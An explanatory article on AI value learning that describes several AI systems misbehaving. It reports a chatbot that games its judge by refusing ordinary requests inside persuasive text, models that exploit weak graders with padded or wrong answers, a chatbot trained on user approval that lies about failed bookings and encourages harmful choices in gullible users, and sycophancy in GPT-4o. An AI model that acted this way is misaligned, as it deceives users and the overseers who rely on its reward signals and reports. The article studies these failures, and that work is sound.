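Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach language models to predict moral judgements, so developers need to teach this explicitly. The table supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points when it was shown some examples, which put it ahead of GPT-4, a much stronger model that was shown none. Some of Delphi's lead probably reflects the dataset's conventions, such as when to call an act "okay" and when to call it "good", and Delphi had over a million examples to learn them from. Delphi reached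 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,400.

GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Conventions probably still mattered for the somewhat later GPT-4o, because training it on consensus ratings improved its predictions in Epstein and colleagues' study of values in posts.

### What the average score concealed

Delphi's test questions came from the same sources as its training data, but the public could ask it anything. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as "reasonable", spending $15,000 or $15 million as "okay", and spending $15 billion as "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it rated becoming a robot as "bad" but becoming a cyborg as "acceptable". Users also got racist and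 sexist verdicts from Delphi, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

The researchers tested Delphi for such biases by combining 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counting every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, and it was highest for poor and homeless people.

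When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. One reading is that Delphi had learned both how the world treats homeless people and how people think it ought to treat them, and that the word "should" determined which of the two its answer reflected. A designer who wants to measure what people value would need to consider this difference when wording every query.

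Delphi's accuracy on other cultures' norms was uneven. It correctly labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also labelled eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues tried two fixes. For Delphi+, they collected new judgements on questions that the public demo had answered badly and added them to the training data. This reduced the errors on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other fix, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules to the learned verdicts. Given a question about mass genocide for the greater good, the system first splits the act into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each, which may be positive for "achieve a greater good" and negative for "mass genocide". It adds the verdicts of written principles, such as a rule against killing, and marks which verdicts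 contradict each other. A solver then looks for the set of verdicts that violates the fewest of these logical links, and reads the final answer from it. People can inspect each step, but someone has to choose the principles.

### Whether a crowd can settle what is right

Better accuracy would not satisfy all of Delphi's critics. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued that such a model can at best reproduce the answers that one population would have given at one time. They contrast this with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging can cancel out people's errors there because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but there is no similar way to check the average answer to a moral question.

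Majorities have often been wrong by later standards. Talat and colleagues mention the past acceptance of slavery, and prejudice against Roma people, which most people in parts of Europe still hold. A model trained on a representative sample of such a population would learn the prejudice. Views on slavery changed because people argued against the prevailing view, but people can't argue with a model that only returns verdicts.

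Talat and colleagues' second point is that to call an act wrong is to say that people shouldn't do it, whatever the model's makers intended. They were replying to Jiang and colleagues, who had called Delphi a *descriptive* model, one that reports what people think without ruling on what is right. If 60% of annotators call an act wrong and 40% call it acceptable, the usual training loss is smallest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 60%. That probability describes opinion. If the software then displays only "it's wrong", users see a ruling, with no sign that 40% of annotators called the act acceptable.

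Talat and colleagues also objected to the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice rather than a moral judgement. Short texts omit circumstances that affect people's judgements, and one experiment found that participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. It is also hard to say who is responsible when a verdict does harm, since no crowdworker gave that verdict and the model can't be held responsible. Talat and colleagues would prefer AI systems with safety features that, like seat belts, protect people without any understanding of ethics.

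Jiang and colleagues answer that they aimed only to describe moral judgements, and that conclusions about how people or machines ought to act would need further arguments. They defend starting from people's judgements by arguing that scientists should not choose moral principles for everyone. They follow an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to overrule widely held beliefs, and Jiang and colleagues agree that crowdsourced judgements need this kind of correction.

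The reply works for Delphi as a tool for studying opinion, but it does not address using Delphi's verdicts to decide what a system does. The test on human rights already went beyond describing opinion, because it counted any denial of a right as an error, whatever the crowd believed. Both sides therefore accept that a majority can be wrong. They disagree about whether researchers should build a machine that issues verdicts and then correct it, or leave the verdicts to people.

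LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. They suggest talking about values instead, because this makes it obvious that one has to ask whose values they are. A test like ETHICS can still be useful, but a score of 90% is a rate of agreement with particular people on selected questions.

### Toxicity as a score

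Online forums have long used models that make narrower judgements. Perspective, a free service from Google's incubator Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. Moderators can use the scores to decide which comments to check first. The SI Lab's *Google (Jigsaw – Perspective API)* lists more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages, and says the score measures the "perceived impact" a comment might have on a conversation.

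This definition makes the vague idea of harm measurable by using people's perception of it instead. A model that predicts those perceptions accurately will also reproduce their biases. If raters perceive a dialect as rude, the model will give the dialect's speakers higher toxicity scores. Scoring a comment without its context may also penalise the victim of an insult, because someone who repeats an insult to report it uses the same words as the person who made it.

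Such errors can also affect language models. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective to test the output of their language models and to remove harmful text from training data. If a filter wrongly removes texts in a dialect, the model is trained on less of that dialect.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026, because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. A forum that hides comments above a certain score will have to choose its threshold again if it switches to another model, because a score of 0.8 from that model may not mean the same as 0.8 from Perspective.

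### Did specifying values turn out to be easy?

Long before these models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that human value is too complex to write down. In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant this by throwing her out of the building. If the wish also required her to survive, she could still come out horribly burned, so it would have to mention her health too, and then everything else the wisher values. Yudkowsky also considers value fragile, meaning that an objective that captures most of it can still lead to a terrible outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes gives conditions under which this is true.

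Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened this case. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) defines specifying values as producing an explicit function whose judgements of outcomes match ordinary people's fairly well. A system that merely understands human values may not provide such a function, since it could lie or not answer. But GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function.

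The main reply is that MIRI's researchers never doubted that an advanced AI would understand people. They thought the hard part was making it care. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that most of the alignment problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than in choosing the target. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 used contraception to illustrate the difference between understanding and caring. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise know exactly what its makers intended and pursue something else.

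Barnett accepts that knowing human values is different from caring about them, and that GPT-4's good answers do not show that it cares. He claims that MIRI had described *both* as hard to achieve. He quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom that floods a room while filling a cauldron. He blamed the flood on an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about, which is a failure of specification.

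Barnett's quotations are good evidence that MIRI expected trouble with specification too. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such language ability arriving so early. The implications for future systems are less clear. ETHICS and Delphi support Barnett's view for everyday acts on which people agree, and GPT-4 did fairly well on Delphi's questions without special training. The evidence is weaker for contested questions, unfamiliar cultures and extreme outcomes.

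Barnett thinks a function is adequate if it is about as good as human judgement, and that asking for more is unreasonable. He points out that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements an ordinary person would make, not those of an ideal moral judge. A critic can answer that the standard should depend on the use. An occasional absurd score does little damage when people ask a model about ordinary events, but a powerful system searching for the highest-scoring outcome may find the absurd scores first.

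Both sides nevertheless reject programming human values by hand. MIRI's 2017 agenda already proposed that machines learn them from data, much as software learns to recognise cats, and Barnett says the complexity of value shows little more than that such learning is needed. He also grants that GPT-4 had not completely solved the specification problem. Neither side treats a correct answer to a moral question as proof that a system will act on it.

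## What happens when a learned judgement becomes the training objective

The tests of ETHICS and Delphi measured a model's accuracy on examples that people had written or collected. Using such a model as a judge to train a second model is a harder test, because training keeps changing the second model's answers in whatever direction scores better. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, even a rare one, training can make that kind common. A judge that is right about nearly all ordinary answers can therefore be wrong about most of the answers it scores later in training.

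### From paired comparisons to a trained chatbot

In RLHF, the pairs of answers that annotators compare come from a chatbot that has already learned to answer prompts from examples. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, the score. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice:

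loss = −log(1/(1 + e^(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))))

Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A points out the risk, answer B only encourages the user, and the annotator picks A. The untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, so it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss is −0.69 with respect to A's score and 0.69 with respect to B's. If training could change the two scores directly, a step size of 0.5 would raise A to about 0.55 and lower B to about 0.66. The probability would rise to 47% and the loss would fall to 0.75. But training changes the model's parameters, so the same step also changes the scores of many answers that no annotator has seen.

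In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the chatbot's high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence from the original chatbot

The best possible result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the original chatbot gives a sensible answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With β = 1, the flattering answer becomes 45% likely. With β = 0.25, it becomes more than 99% likely. The penalty limits how much the reward model's errors can change the chatbot's answers, but it limits improvements in the same way.

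### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

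They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

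reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. A large a means that quality improves quickly at first, and a large b means that the proxy's errors soon take over. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
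|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers would be no better than choosing the best of six. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

Training against larger proxies produced higher peak gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

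The fall also shows that normally distributed, independent errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much more optimisation a developer can afford after collecting more comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

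gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, so a developer should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data. If the gain followed the formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

Their experiments covered that range, and the peak gold score grew that slowly. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in √log M, so the slow growth is better established than its exact square-root form. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. The researchers used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot.

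### Judges that agree with the gold standard

Many developers now use a general language model to grade answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 scores, then trained chatbots to score well with the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

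Almost every chatbot ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained it. The gold judge's scores were very different:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's final view of the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| Same, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Poor |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Poor |
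| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Very good |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore barely predicted which judge would remain reliable during training. Larger judges of the first kind only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

The chatbot in the last row, which scored best, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to surround the refusal with text that persuaded a judge it was correct. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter it, but the strategy still worked. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, the same small chatbot beat the reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger systems.

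This weakens every experiment that uses a model in place of people, including the two before it. Such an experiment can detect answers that the small judge overrates but the gold judge does not. If both judges overrate an answer, the curve keeps rising and the experiment misses the error.

Mathematics avoids the problem, because software can check the final answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school-level word problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 150 steps of training had these effects on 200 new problems:

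| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Software check of the answer | 61% → 65% | – |

The strongest judge accepted a neat solution that was correct until its last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. Better judges accepted wrong solutions less often, but training with any of them did not clearly improve accuracy, while rewarding correct answers did. The models are very small by current standards, and each result averages two to four training runs.

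*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains why developers who test a judge before training and fix its worst errors may fix the wrong ones. Training can reinforce a bad kind of answer only if the judge rewards it and the model already produces it sometimes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of answers with flaw A and 30% of answers with flaw B, but the model produces flaw A once in 10,000 answers and flaw B once in 20. Flaw B will earn undeserved reward more than 150 times as often. In all of the study's first runs, a measure that combined both rates identified the flaw that training exploited first, while the judge's error rate alone did so in only one run. One judge was also exploited more often than the less accurate model it was developed from.

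### Thumbs-up as a reward

Chatbot companies can also collect free judgements from their users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside an answer. Like clicks and emoji reactions, these ratings are plentiful and record how someone felt at that moment.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

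OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weights on these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Adding a signal can reduce the main signal's influence even if the main signal stays the same, just as giving replies more weight can put a provocative post at the top of a feed.

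OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. The post does not compare the update with and without that data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy the data caused. The company's first, broader explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025) and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

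OpenAI's tests missed the fault. The automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, but this was a weak check because it counted thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test numbers instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

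OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail. Using only thumbs-down ratings would not solve the problem, because people can also give a thumbs-down to an accurate answer they dislike.

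### Learning which users will approve

Five months before the GPT-4o update, an experiment showed how much worse the problem could become. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3 8B, a small open chatbot that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

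In one setting, users talked to the chatbot about a personal problem and approved if it supported a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. Other users asked for advice about risky behaviour or asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of risky actions, and agreed with extreme political views.

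Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with only a small share of susceptible users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot still learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. The results were similar when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

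Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to target the few users who reward encouragement over honesty, even when a large majority rewards honesty. Suppose 98% of users approve only of honest advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can get at most 98% approval, by being honest. One that can tell the groups apart can get 100%. Such targeting is harder with paid annotators, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

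The researchers then tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour largely persisted even when these made up 75% of the data. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. None of the four versions of this filter they tried, including one with a list of written principles, was clearly the best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter did not flag as harmful.

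Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did not eliminate the behaviour. Reading a sample of conversations could also miss it. Even if the chatbot misbehaved with every susceptible user, someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

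The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose the settings because they expected problems there. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation starting from an ordinary model, but not how often real ratings would reward it. The same behaviour appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small chatbot.

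### Sycophancy in deployed assistants

Withdrawing one update did not end sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This difference is relative, so if people had affirmed 40% of actions, the models would have affirmed about 60%.

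An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that some of the cases came from the Reddit forum that had also supplied stories and verdicts for ETHICS. The models often sided with posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On a separate set of problematic actions, they endorsed the user's behaviour 47% of the time on average. A model can learn to predict such verdicts for a benchmark like ETHICS and still avoid telling the person concerned.

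Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. The earlier version reports that participants also became more convinced they were right and trusted and relied on the AI more. Together, these effects make approval a poor objective, because users reward answers that serve them and the people around them badly, and a company that judged its chatbot by ratings or return visits would see an improvement.

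These studies do not establish that approval ratings caused the sycophancy. Williams and colleagues noted that it could also come from the text models are first trained on, and nobody outside the companies can compare the same assistant with and without its feedback training. The first results date from 2025, and companies have since replaced their leading models.

Disagreeing more often is also only a partial remedy for sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire with 877 participants, who read conversations and rated the chatbot. It identified three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People disliked obsequiousness but liked excitement, and they rated chatbots that seemed more sycophantic as more empathetic too. If a developer penalised the overall score, training could therefore remove warmth along with flattery.

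### Written principles and the model that applies them

Developers can try to replace approval with explicit standards. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Bai and others at Anthropic published in 2022. In the first stage, a chatbot answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the chatbot on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the chatbot produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

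Only the annotator has changed, so the Bradley–Terry loss and the risk of over-optimisation stay the same. The advantage is that people can read, debate and rewrite the principles, whereas the reasons behind thousands of thumbs-ups remain unknown. But the principles affect training only through a model's interpretation of them, which is also learned.

Publishing a standard does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. OpenAI had also considered agreement with the Model Spec when it chose reward signals. But while it tested extensively for safety and for which instructions a model should follow first, it had no comparable tests for sycophancy. The company concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that each goal needs strong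 tests. A developer can therefore follow a specification closely where it measures compliance and depart from it elsewhere without noticing.

More recent methods write separate criteria for every prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this approach with medical and scientific questions. A model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight they carry:

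reward = weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose the criteria for answering a question about a headache are naming the likely cause (weight 5), saying when to see a doctor (3), and mentioning two side effects of a drug (2). An answer that meets the first two criteria but mentions only one side effect should get 0.8. If the grader misses the omission and gives it 1.0, training won't reward the model for adding the second side effect.

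The researchers trained one chatbot with a weak grader and another with a strong one, and checked both with a panel of three leading models from different companies. They looked at criteria that an answer had newly met according to the grader, and counted how many of these all three panel members rejected:

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
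| Strong (gpt-oss-120b) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, so it would have looked acceptable on an ordinary test. Both graders wrongly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied what they should have stated, or were merely on the right topic.

Better grading solved only part of the problem. The panel compared the original chatbot's answers with those it gave after training on medical questions with the strong grader. Panel members preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for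 conciseness.

The criteria probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. A chatbot can therefore score higher by writing more, and its answers did grow longer and contain more false claims. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes, except that here people could read the entire objective in plain English.

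The evidence has limits. The panel consisted of models, although its decisions matched those of medical and scientific experts about as well as experts match each other. The researchers trained each version only once and did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would restore quality.

Comparing a chatbot's answers with and without the criteria in view can help show when to stop training. As training proceeds, a chatbot that has absorbed the criteria should write much the same answers either way. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's scores kept rising. A developer could therefore use it to stop in time without needing a panel.

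*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes changing the objective during training by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at every step, so that the chatbot cannot rely on a fixed template that satisfies the whole list. This may make the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot penalise a fault that is not on the list. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against particular faults and updating the list as training reveals new faults, so somebody still has to read the answers and identify the faults.

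## Experiments that re-rank feeds by social and personal values

Feeds are easier to experiment on than chatbots. Researchers can reorder a feed's posts without the platform's help, and the new order takes effect at once. By contrast, a developer who adds a value to a chatbot's objective has to retrain the chatbot to see what changes.

Volunteers install a browser extension. When a volunteer opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server. A language model scores each post for some value, the server reorders the posts, and the extension displays them. The control group's posts also go through the server but return in their original order, so both groups experience the same delay.

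With this method, researchers re-rank the feed from outside the platform, so they can only rearrange posts the platform's own ranking has already selected, unless they add posts from elsewhere. They also can't change what people see in a phone app.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, adapted a measure that political scientists had already tested to score posts. The measure covers eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They rewrote each attitude as an instruction to GPT-4 and added its eight ratings to get one score per post.

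They first tested the idea with human labels, on a feed they had prepared. Among 1,380 Democrats and Republicans, those whose feed put antidemocratic posts at the bottom felt 0.25 standard deviations (SD) less animosity towards the other party than those who saw an engagement-based feed. Replacing the posts altogether had an effect of 0.20 SD. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones, and a second experiment, which used GPT-4's scores with 558 people, found the same 0.25 SD effect. The new feeds did not reduce engagement or satisfaction. But none of the participants were using their own feeds, and experiments on real feeds have since produced much smaller effects.

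### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

Jia and colleagues decided which value the feed should serve. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left that decision to users. In their system, GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the system sorts posts by a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight of value × strength of value in the post

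Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1, and leaves the rest at 0. Four invented posts would then score as follows:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick friend | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A manager thanks her team for a prize | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| A photograph of a sunset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A founder boasts of crushing his rivals | 0 | 6 | 5 | −2 |

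This has the same form as a platform's ranking score, with values in place of predicted clicks and replies, and it has some of the same weaknesses. A post that expresses several favoured values moderately can outrank one that expresses a single value strongly. Also, the lowest rating is 0, which applies both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. A post mocking sick people would get 0 for caring, as the sunset post does, so a high weight on caring would not push it below the sunset post.

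Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether the weights had a visible effect, using posts from participants' own feeds on X. They showed each person two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side, one in X's order and one sorted by value, and asked which was which. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the system sorted by one value that the participant held strongly. People picked the right feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring, but only 47.1%, no better than chance, for respect, which Schwartz calls interpersonal conformity.

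In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. If everyone who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, people truly recognised their feed in only about 45% of trials with one slider and about 23% with several. Recognition fell once people changed more than one slider, then levelled off. The comparison of one slider with several was exploratory, and the planned test for a steady decline with each extra slider found no significant effect.

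The new order was almost unrelated to X's. The researchers compared the two using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, tau averaged 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low tau is evidence that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion, because sorting the posts at random would also give a tau of about 0. Evidence that X's selection goes against users' values comes from the audit by some of the same researchers.

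Participants' slider settings correlated with their answers to a standard values questionnaire, at 0.39 on average, and the resulting feeds contained more about other people's welfare. The ordinary feeds were strongest in pleasure and novelty, according to the Jahanbakhsh and colleagues project page, which reports a total of 212,663 posts. Without a sample of posts that X had not ranked, it is impossible to tell how much of that emphasis came from the algorithm and how much from what people post.

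Each participant used the system for a single session, so the study doesn't show whether they would keep their feeds. Participants also couldn't use the sliders to ask for something like "more about caring, but only in political posts". Some found it hard to choose which few sliders to move, while others found 19 overwhelming. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language. CTRL-Rec, a method Carroll and others proposed in 2025, works this way. During training, a language model judges which items would satisfy various written requests, and a smaller model learns to approximate those judgements. The recommender can then respond to a new request without running the language model on every item.

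### Taking the ranking away

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is to show posts in chronological order. Guess and others tested this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on people's feelings about the parties. The chronological feeds contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

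Gauthier and others (*Nature*, 2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on affective polarization.

These results are relevant to Australia, which moved towards chronological defaults in 2026. A chronological default removes the platform's objective without adding any value in its place. Two large experiments on three platforms give little reason to expect that it would make people less hostile to their opponents, though they can't rule out effects that take years or appear only when everybody's feed changes. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as giving people a feed whose order they can understand.

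### Fewer hostile posts, and more

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so a helpful change may cancel out a harmful one. A narrower experiment re-ranks only the kind of post that researchers suspect of causing harm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 US election.

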